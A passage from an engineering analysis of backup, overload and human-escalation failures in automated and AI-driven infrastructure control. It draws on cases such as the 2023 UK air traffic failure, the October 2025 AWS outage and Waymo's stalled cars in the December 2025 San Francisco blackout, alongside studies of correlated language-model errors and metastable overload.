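In Ohio, the fault passed to the backup in a program's state. In the UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023, the backup failed because it ran the same software on the same input as the primary. NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control, used ordinary automation to convert flight plans into a form its controllers could use. The system had a primary and a backup in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds.

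At 08:32 the primary received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected one with the code DVL. It matched this code to Deauville in France, but in the original plan DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The primary detected the contradiction and disconnected itself to keep false data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same result and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

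The failover itself worked as the engineers had intended. Its main purpose was to protect against hardware failures, and the hardware was fine.

In a typical busy hour the system processed 700 to 800 flight plans, with peaks of about 900. Staff entering plans by hand at seven terminals could process about 60 an hour. Stored plans for the next four hours gave some protection but went out of date as flights changed. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00.

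The engineers' attempts to restart the system failed because the faulty plan was still first in a queue outside it. Each time they reconnected the system, the queue sent the same plan again. The manufacturer's engineers, whom NATS contacted after four hours, found that the plan had to be moved to a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

On that day 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace, against a forecast of 7,536, according to NATS's own investigation. The difference includes cancelled flights and flights that avoided UK airspace. Another 575 flights left late, by about 1 hour 50 minutes on average. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that delays and cancellations affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS recorded no safety incidents during the failure, which is evidence that stopping and restricting traffic protected the aircraft.

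It is less clear whether the whole system had to stop because of one plan. NATS argued that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and that sending wrong data to controllers would have been worse. The review panel thought the software should have been designed to set the faulty plan aside. Later tests support the panel's view. The 2018 version had a check that would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest, but the manufacturer left the check out of its 2021 rewrite.

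A second, different program might also have helped. According to the panel's report, NATS uses such diversity in its radio and radar systems, but developing and testing different versions is expensive. The existing software had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this problem, so the expense was hard to justify in advance. A cheaper measure is to record which input the primary was processing when it stopped, and to withhold that input from the backup until a person has looked at it. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design shouldn't have allowed the backup to receive a plan that had just stopped the primary.

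Two copies of one AI model would have the same weakness. The randomness in a language model might lead the second copy to a different answer, but this is not a reliable safeguard. An AI controller might also behave worse than the NATS software, which detected a contradiction and stopped within seconds. The AI might instead accept the impossible route and pass it on.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

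Backups appear very powerful when failures are independent. Suppose each of two systems fails with probability 0.001 when the utility needs it. The chance that both fail together is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a software error present in both. Engineers call this share the beta factor (β).

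The beta factor is still the default model of shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose parts can fail simultaneously. With p for the probability that one system fails, the chance that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first part covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With β at 10 percent, the first part is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if the systems failed independently.

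| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both systems fail |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 50 percent | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third system of the same kind barely helps. If the common cause disables all three, the chance of losing everything stays at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in a billion for three independent systems. Once a utility has one backup, removing a shared cause of failure usually helps more than buying another copy.

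The switch between the systems can also fail. If it fails in one of every hundred primary failures, this alone adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten times the figure for two independent systems. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI agents whose answers a program combines by majority vote. The group fails at least as often as the program that counts the votes, however many agents there are.

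### Whether AI models fail together

Nobody has published a measurement of what share of failures among AI controllers of infrastructure comes from common causes. Studies of AI models on other tasks suggest that the share could be large.

Some of the closest evidence comes from programming. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and ran them on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, even when different companies' models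 had written them in different programming languages.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so finding one good program would have worked better than combining three at random.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was 27 percent when one model wrote all three programs and 44 percent when different models did. Rewording the instructions made little difference, which is a reason to doubt that giving the same model a new prompt produces an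 independent backup.

The failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a bad sign for infrastructure, where the backup is most likely to be needed in unusual conditions.

When language models get the same question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions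 right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

These percentages matter because a utility might run two models side by side and start a handover when they disagree, which would miss cases where both make the same mistake. The percentages are not beta factors, because they start from questions that the models have already got wrong, whereas β also depends on how often one model fails when the other does.

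The overlap also extends to questions without fixed answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models that differ more seems to reduce shared errors somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared texts from 38 models, measuring similarity by how much a compression program could exploit the patterns they shared. On a scale where zero means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. This is an association between pairs of models, so it doesn't prove that making two models write differently would make them fail differently.

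Tunctürk and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They had three models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for chemicals. For chemicals with several warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the weakest made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three models failed once in 70 runs, less often than the researchers had calculated by assuming that the models failed independently. But the test covered only nine chemicals in all, and the vote did no better than the best model alone.

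### What this means for a backup

A second copy of the same model on another server protects against a broken server, but offers little protection against a misjudgement or a faulty update that reaches both copies. If, for illustration, an AI controller fails once in 1,000 times and a copy would repeat 60 percent of those failures, both fail together about once in 1,700 times, so the backup removes only about 40 percent of the risk. A model from another company may share fewer errors, but the studies give no reason to treat its failures as independent.

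For the pumping station, the PLC's simple start-and-stop rule is probably a better backup than another language model, because it can't misread a maintenance report and engineers can test it thoroughly. If only 2 percent of failures shared a cause, and the PLC failed as often as the AI controller, both would fail together about one time in 48,000.

Even very different controllers can fail from the same outside cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car whose steering control fails on a slippery road. The fallback is to brake to a stop, but the slippery road also prevents the car from braking in time. At the pumping station, a depth sensor stuck at 4 metres would give both the AI controller and the PLC a false reading. A separate float switch, which starts the pump when the water drops to a certain level, would still work. It would need its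 own wiring to the motor starter, because a switch that sends its signal through the PLC fails when the PLC does.

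## Overload and why it can outlast its cause

A system or person is overloaded when work arrives faster than they can complete it. Engineers also call a power line overloaded when it carries more current than it can carry without overheating. Extra computers help an overloaded controller, but a hot line cools only when less current flows through it. Each kind of overload can cause the other. When an overloaded line shuts down, it may set off hundreds of alarms in the control centre. If the control centre then falls behind, it may act too late to stop the next line from shutting down.

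A delay of ten seconds hardly matters to a reservoir but is too long for regulating a grid's frequency.

### How a correct command becomes a wrong one

Suppose the grid's frequency drops and a controller orders a power plant to raise its output. The order is correct when sent, but it waits 30 seconds in a queue. By then other plants have restored the frequency, so the extra power pushes it too high. The controller then orders a reduction, which also arrives late, and the frequency swings up and down.

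Numbered grants of control don't prevent this, because the late order comes from the controller in charge. Giving each command an expiry time would help, so that the plant rejects any order older than, say, five seconds. The controller can also check the frequency again just before it sends the order. Discarding expired work saves capacity too, since an overloaded controller that always takes the oldest task first may spend all its time on orders that are already useless.

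### The simplest queue

Delays grow long before a controller reaches its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose a controller can make 100 decisions a minute, so that each takes 0.6 seconds on average if nothing else is waiting.

| Arrivals per minute | Mean time | Mean number waiting or in progress |
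|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 seconds | 1 |
| 80 | 3 seconds | 4 |
| 90 | 6 seconds | 9 |
| 99 | 60 seconds | 99 |

Going from 90 arrivals a minute to 99 increases the work by 10 percent and makes the mean time ten times longer. At 100 or more, the formula does not apply because the queue keeps growing. The last column follows from Little's law, which states that the mean number of requests present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each one stays. In this model, one request in 20 takes more than three times the mean, or over 18 seconds at 90 arrivals a minute.

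The formula assumes that the controller handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and that the queue has unlimited room. It also assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. The last assumption is that nobody gives up or sends a request twice.

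Several of these assumptions fail in an emergency. One failed line can set off many alarms at once, so they don't arrive independently. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) found that a model with exponential times can differ considerably from their more detailed simulations, especially when repeated requests multiply the work. The formula is therefore better for seeing how quickly delays grow than for predicting the delay in a storm.

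### What AI adds

A PLC takes about the same time for every cycle of its program, but a language model's response time depends on how much text it reads and writes and on how busy its provider is. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 study of hosted models, found that slow responses depended on the combination of model and provider, so a model's speed on one service is a poor guide to its speed on another. It also found that some providers returned error messages marked as successes. A program that relies on the marking won't switch to a backup when it should.

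Language models also have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once. During a storm, the alarms, measurements and maintenance notes may exceed it. The agent's software then has to shorten them and may leave out an important reading. Adding a second agent doesn't enlarge the first one's window.

Many agents may share one provider, and even one account. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared an Anthropic account. Three failed with connection errors, although the service had enough capacity to handle all 11 one after another. The paper estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In simulations with ten or more agents, 72 to 100 percent failed when nothing coordinated them, compared with 0 to 18 percent when a program spaced out their requests and retried failed ones.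 The simulated agents stopped for good at the first error they couldn't recover from, so agents that can resume their work should do better.

Using several providers helps only if they don't fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within about half an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also had trouble, which it blamed on the faults at Claude and Grok. OpenAI attributed its own failure to a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's to an outage at a computing centre in Memphis. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) mentions speculation about simultaneous problems at Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the companies published no common cause. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a utility that relied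 on all three would have been in difficulty either way.

Emergencies also bring harder cases. If each decision takes 25 percent longer than usual, a capacity of 100 decisions a minute falls to 80. A controller that was keeping up with 90 requests a minute is now overloaded, even though requests are arriving no faster.

When an agent gets no answer in time, it has to decide whether to repeat its command. The first command may have worked, so repeating it may do the action twice. This is harmless for "set the starting level to 3.2 metres" but not for "raise the starting level by 0.2 metres". Engineers can attach a unique key to each command so that the receiver recognises a repeat, but this works only if the agent reuses the key when it repeats the command. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on simulated software tasks. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in 39 of 40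 decisions when an extra key was described one way, but in only 10 of 40 when it was described another way. Two related models got all 40 right, but Luna's result is still a good reason to let ordinary software handle the keys.

### A backlog that keeps itself going

Repeated requests can also keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. Ordinary overload ends by itself. If a controller that can handle 100 requests a minute receives 120 a minute for ten minutes, it builds up a backlog of 200. Once arrivals return to 90 a minute, the backlog shrinks by ten a minute and disappears after 20 minutes. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that in a metastable failure, performance stays low after the shock has passed.

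Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* with a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Its clients, the programs that use it, send 30 new requests per step. A client resends its request every four steps until it gets an answer.

Suppose a server receives 30 requests a step and answers 35, and a short surge leaves a backlog of 70. The server works through those 70 in two steps, so it answers each new request before the client would repeat it. The backlog shrinks by 5 a step and is gone after 14 steps.

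Demand is back at 30 new requests a step, which the server could handle if it had no backlog. But with a backlog of 210, a new request waits six steps, and its client repeats it after four. Once these repeats arrive steadily, the server receives 60 requests a step, half of them repeats, and the backlog grows by 25 a step. When the backlog reaches 350, the wait is ten steps, clients send each request three times, and 90 requests arrive every step. Much of the server's work is now useless, because it is answering copies of requests it has already answered.

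The tipping point is roughly where the wait equals the time before a repeat:

35 requests a step × 4 steps = 140 requests.

A backlog slightly above 140 causes only a few repeats and may still drain, so the exact point depends on their timing.

A shorter queue can prevent the failure. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could answer ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for an answer before repeating a request, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge of 15 requests a second, the server recovered if its queue could hold only 35 requests, but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the clients' five-second limit, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. The server with the shorter queue has to turn some requests away, which is a form of load shedding.

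### Two accounts of the cause

Bronson and colleagues named these failures in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In their account, a system can be stable, vulnerable or in metastable failure. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable one copes with its normal load, but a large enough shock can push it into metastable failure, which sustains itself.

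Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 percent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

Huang and colleagues extended the account by distinguishing what triggers a failure from what sustains it. The trigger and the sustaining effect each either add load or reduce capacity. They searched hundreds of public incident reports and counted 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, though their table lists 21 and marks several as only plausible. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the incidents, and engineers used load shedding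 in over 55 percent. One incident at IBM lasted more than three days.

These counts show that the problem occurs well beyond one company's software, but not how common it is, because they come from a search for severe failures in reports that organisations had chosen to publish. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. This is encouraging for infrastructure, because engineers can draw on that older experience.

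Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that the earlier account describes symptoms without explaining them. They trace the failure to a cycle of components, each of which disturbs the next while trying to restore its own normal state. In the example, the client repeats a request to get its answer, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order and wastes time on old copies, so other clients wait and repeat their requests. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. But the cycle doesn't always lead to failure, because the outcome depends on the order in which the components act.

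This suggests different remedies. The server could keep repeats in a separate queue and answer new requests first, or clients could wait longer after each failed attempt. Either would stop the growth without turning customers away. The newer account also covers failures that don't look like overload, such as servers that keep switching on and off. It is less proven in practice, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied their design method to models of past incidents, not to running systems. The two accounts are compatible. Huang's categories help engineers recognise a metastable failure from an incident report, while the search for cycles may help them find one in a design before it happens.

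### Measurements on AI agents

In 2026, several research groups measured metastable failures in servers that run AI agents. These failures stem from how agents use a language model, because an agent resends its whole conversation with every call, including the results of its earlier steps. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a typical call contained about 25,600 tokens, or pieces of words, and 98 percent of them had already appeared in the previous call. The server saves work by keeping the processed text in memory and processing only what is new.

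When too many agents are active, their conversations no longer fit in that memory. The server discards some of the stored text and has to process the affected conversations again from the start. This slows down calls, so agents take longer to finish, and by Little's law more of them are active at once. The server then discards even more text.

Lu and colleagues gave a server a steady load and then a ten-minute surge. The server recovered within 20 minutes when requests rose by a third, but it didn't recover when they doubled. The typical wait for the start of an answer then rose from about 0.2 seconds to 60, and useful output over the next hour was 88 percent lower than without the surge. Before the surge, the server had used only a twelfth of its capacity for processing text, so the usual measures of load gave little warning.

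In another run, with a burst of short tasks, Lu and colleagues ended the tasks left over from the burst, and service recovered within two minutes. When they let those tasks finish, the last took up to 25 more minutes, and the backlog of ordinary tasks kept growing even after the burst tasks were gone. The ordinary load was then enough to sustain the failure. *Inside the Trap* (2026) reports a similar collapse, from experiments run before Lu's paper appeared.

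Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, provide the clearest evidence that past load can keep a server degraded. They ran 12 pairs of tests in which both servers received the same tasks at the same times, but one also received a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, only the server with the burst stayed degraded until the end of the 90-minute test. Both servers failed in two pairs, and neither did in one. With the text store switched off, the server was slower from the start, but the burst left only an ordinary backlog.

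They also tested ways to recover collapsed servers. Limiting new tasks rescued only one of seven, because the tasks already admitted kept competing for memory. Suspending some of those tasks rescued all seven within six minutes, but after the rescue a typical task took 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 on a healthy server. In a storm, a suspended task might be the one that keeps a pump running, so a utility would have to decide beforehand which agents may wait.

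In a further test, Huang and Liu kept the number of arriving tasks the same but switched from short tasks to long ones, similar to an emergency that brings harder cases. The server collapsed in both runs, even without a burst of tasks.

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded a server for 107 seconds and then returned the load to 60 percent of its capacity. Service recovered in eight to nine minutes if clients did not repeat unanswered requests. When clients repeated them up to three times, none of the requests made in the next 12 minutes got a complete answer. Each request could lead to four attempts, which could raise the load from 60 to 240 percent of capacity.

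Having the server stop working on requests that clients had abandoned helped a little, but clients still received only 12 to 38 percent of the answers, because much of the server's work was on requests it later cancelled. Limiting repeats to 10 percent of first attempts restored service, but many requests from the surge never got an answer. Attaching each repeat to the work already under way delivered all the answers, though some came late. This method seems better for a report that an operator needs even if it is late, but worse for a command that expires in seconds.

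All of these experiments used one or a few servers, smaller open models, and synthetic or replayed tasks. Huang and Liu acknowledge that they have no evidence from servers in commercial use. A large provider can move work between many machines, which may prevent the collapse or spread it. The experiments show that the failure can happen at ordinary loads, but they don't measure how often an infrastructure operator would encounter it.

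### The AWS outage of October 2025

The best-documented recent case of overload that outlasted its cause involves ordinary automation. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage and gives times in Pacific time.

#### An outdated check

Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and look up its network addresses in DNS, the internet's address directory. One program regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive the traffic. Three copies of a second program, called the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the service keeps working if one copy fails. An Enactor checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the one in use.

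That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another Enactor applied a much newer one and began to delete outdated plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check, which had been right at the start, was now out of date. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now live, and at 23:48 all the database's addresses disappeared.

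The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses manually by 02:25. A check at every write, like a PLC's check of numbered grants, would have blocked the old plan. Having three copies protected AWS if any one of them failed, but not if two conflicted.

#### A backlog of leases

The outage continued after the database recovered. The program that manages EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. It needs the database to renew leases, so they had been expiring since 23:48. Customers' existing servers kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

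At 02:25 the program began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the program queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The original fault was gone, but the backlog couldn't clear without intervention.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures, and at 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 05:28, three hours after the database recovered, the program had renewed every lease. A utility that leases control of thousands of devices could face the same backlog, and should test whether its system can renew all the leases at once.

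#### Failovers that removed healthy machines

The delay had also left a backlog of network settings for new servers. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks sometimes failed on working equipment. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, repeatedly removed machines and put them back. This put more load on the health-check system and slowed it. The delayed health checks triggered automatic failovers between data-centre zones, which took more capacity out of service. For some customers, the remaining machines couldn't handle the traffic.

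At 09:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. The engineers kept limits on requests for new servers until 13:50 and switched the failover back on at 14:09. Afterwards AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to restrict how much capacity one load balancer can remove, to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, and to test recovery from lost leases.

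The danger of acting on an outdated check is at least as great with AI agents, which may spend minutes reading and planning between a measurement and a command. Limits on how fast automation can remove equipment are useful whatever software makes the decision. AWS could run its load balancers for hours without automatic failover, but switching off an AI system that controls a process continuously may be harder, because something else has to take over.

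### When passing work on relieves overload

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a 2025 study of 156 serious incidents at AI services, classes their causes as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. It recommends failover for quick recovery. Failover makes sense for many of these failures, but for overload it depends on how much spare capacity the system taking over has.

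Suppose two control centres can each make 100 decisions a minute and each receives 45 requests a minute. The mean time in the simple queue is 1.1 seconds. If one centre takes over all the work, it receives 90 requests a minute and the mean time rises to 6 seconds, which may be acceptable. If each centre had been receiving 60, the one that takes over would receive 120 and fall behind by 20 a minute. It should then accept only part of the work, such as the most urgent 30 requests a minute, and refuse the rest.

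Moving an agent's work to another server can also add work, because the first server may already have the conversation in memory and the new one has to process it from the beginning. Leaving the conversation behind avoids this, but the new model then doesn't know what has happened. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested 750 failovers between AI providers. Backup models could use earlier facts in 99.2 percent of cases when they received the full conversation, and in almost none when they received only the last message. The second result is unsurprising, and Pandey and Singh work for a company that has its own routing product. Their stress test is more informative. It ran 100 conversations at once, with failovers to a backup that limited the number of requests. Retrying at fixed intervals kept the conversations locked out of the backup, while longer waits of random length solved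 the problem.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a case in which reassigning work kept an overload going at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they failed to send the regular signals that showed they were working. A management program put the silent servers to sleep and woke replacements. Because waking took longer than going to sleep, the remaining servers had even more to do, and they failed to send their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. In the researchers' redesign, the program keeps the old servers running until the replacements are ready. Similarly, in a sound handover, the old controller keeps control until the new one has accepted it.

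They also cite a case in which a server overheated after an air-conditioning failure and one program put it to sleep. The program that assigned work wrongly treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

Even a sound handover relieves overload only if the recipient has spare capacity and doesn't depend on whatever is overloaded. If an AI system running forty pumping stations is overloaded in a storm, another agent at the same provider may be just as slow, because it may use the same servers. Returning each station to its own PLC is safer, because each PLC runs only that station and doesn't add to a shared queue.

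## Escalation to people and its limits

When no other machine has room for more work, an automated system can escalate to a person. If that person takes over, the escalation becomes a handover that the machine starts and a human receives. (A person who steps in unasked is using human override, which has its own section.)

Requesting a decision asks less of an operator than requesting that they take control. An operator can judge whether a depth sensor is faulty from a few readings, but to take over pumping they need to know everything a control centre would, including which pump is dismantled and which commands are still pending. A control centre that is full can also refuse to take on another station, while an operator usually can't stop requests from arriving.

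### One disturbance, many requests

Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated units, such as pumping stations or driverless cars. Each sends a request for help once every 100 minutes on average, so an average of ten requests arrive each minute. The company has 20 staff who need a minute for each request, so they can answer 20 a minute and are busy half the time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once every 600 minutes, and the staff soon catch up.

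Suppose a storm causes each of 1,000 units to send staff a request every 10 minutes. Staff then receive 100 requests a minute but can still answer only 20, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute.

If each unit stops work until its request is answered, the backlog grows more and more slowly, because waiting units send no new requests. About 500 units are waiting after ten minutes. The number levels off at 800, four-fifths of the total, when the 200 units still working send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer without a pause. Each answer then takes 40 minutes to arrive.

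Requests for human help arrive together because the units run the same software and meet the same conditions. A rule such as "ask if the sensor looks doubtful" may produce a few questions in an ordinary week and hundreds in a storm. The number of units one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the units ask in the worst hour. A company that plans for the average day gets little warning of overload, because its staff seem to have plenty of time.

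### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented case of too many escalations involves AI rather than ordinary automation. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

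These were requests for a decision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants don't drive the cars and that a car's software can reject their advice. The cars kept operational authority all evening, but some didn't move until a person replied.

Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and for five hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 17:00 the number of requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out. At about 17:55 Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

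#### How many cars stopped

The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 23:00. Only 829 cars entered the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Several accounts of a city supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026 incorrectly give the number of stops as the number of cars, including the official summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Before the filing, Waymo had refused to give regulators the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It still hasn't published how many different cars stopped.

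Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but this figure doesn't show how many crossings a person had confirmed.

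#### How many assistants were on duty

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It has not said how many were on duty on the evening of the blackout.

A shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Even if 7,000 crossings had all taken place within two hours and each had needed an answer, 70 assistants could have handled the roughly 58 requests a minute, provided each answer took a minute. Either the answers took longer, fewer people were free, the cars had many other questions, or the company managed the queue badly. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. Waymo hasn't released the response times that would show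 which explanation is right.

#### How long the emergency services waited

The overload spread to a second queue, the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. According to city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40 percent more calls than usual, phoned the line 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

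A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third that was in their way at the substation fire. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new rides evidently didn't clear the streets of cars that were already stuck. The SFMTA says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

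The telephone line had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response. An exceptional day therefore does not fully explain the delays in December.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need less help with dark signals. A sudden rise in questions about such signals also sets off an internal alert. At the hearing, its representatives described more training for the staff who answer the emergency line, a system for ranking problems by urgency, and better staffing during major incidents. They wouldn't give the number of extra staff or say when capacity would increase.

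Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline largely supports him, since Waymo had five hours between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests, and the cars waited as their designers had intended. But the rule that made the cars wait was part of the software, and Waymo has since changed how it applies.

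### Why people struggle with the cases they receive

More staff would not solve everything, because the people who handle escalations also have limits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work through which people learn a process and keep their skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

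This argument is about industrial automation and does not come from an experiment, but it applies at least as strongly to AI. A programmable logic controller leaves the operator a fairly stable set of cases, whereas each improvement in an AI system removes more of the easy ones, so the operator's job changes with every update. Mancuso et al. (2025) describe a trade-off in which more automation reduces operators' workload but makes them more likely to disengage. One remedy at a waterworks is to have operators control the chemical dosing by hand on a regular schedule, although this is less efficient.

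#### The time people need to regain control

The most precise measurements of how long people take to resume control come from driving simulators. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take over. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and in 26 seconds a car at that speed travels about 800 metres. There was no emergency, so the longest times partly reflect a choice not to hurry. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that people responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task.

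People can take control before they are able to use it well. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. A test that only measures when a hand touches the wheel therefore underestimates the time people need to regain steady control.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a control room, because a driver can see the road, while an operator may have to work out the state of forty reservoirs from a screen. The need to plan for the slowest responses still applies. If most operators can take over a pump within five minutes but some need fifteen, an agent that escalates ten minutes before the reservoir runs dry will sometimes leave the town without water.

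#### Alarm floods

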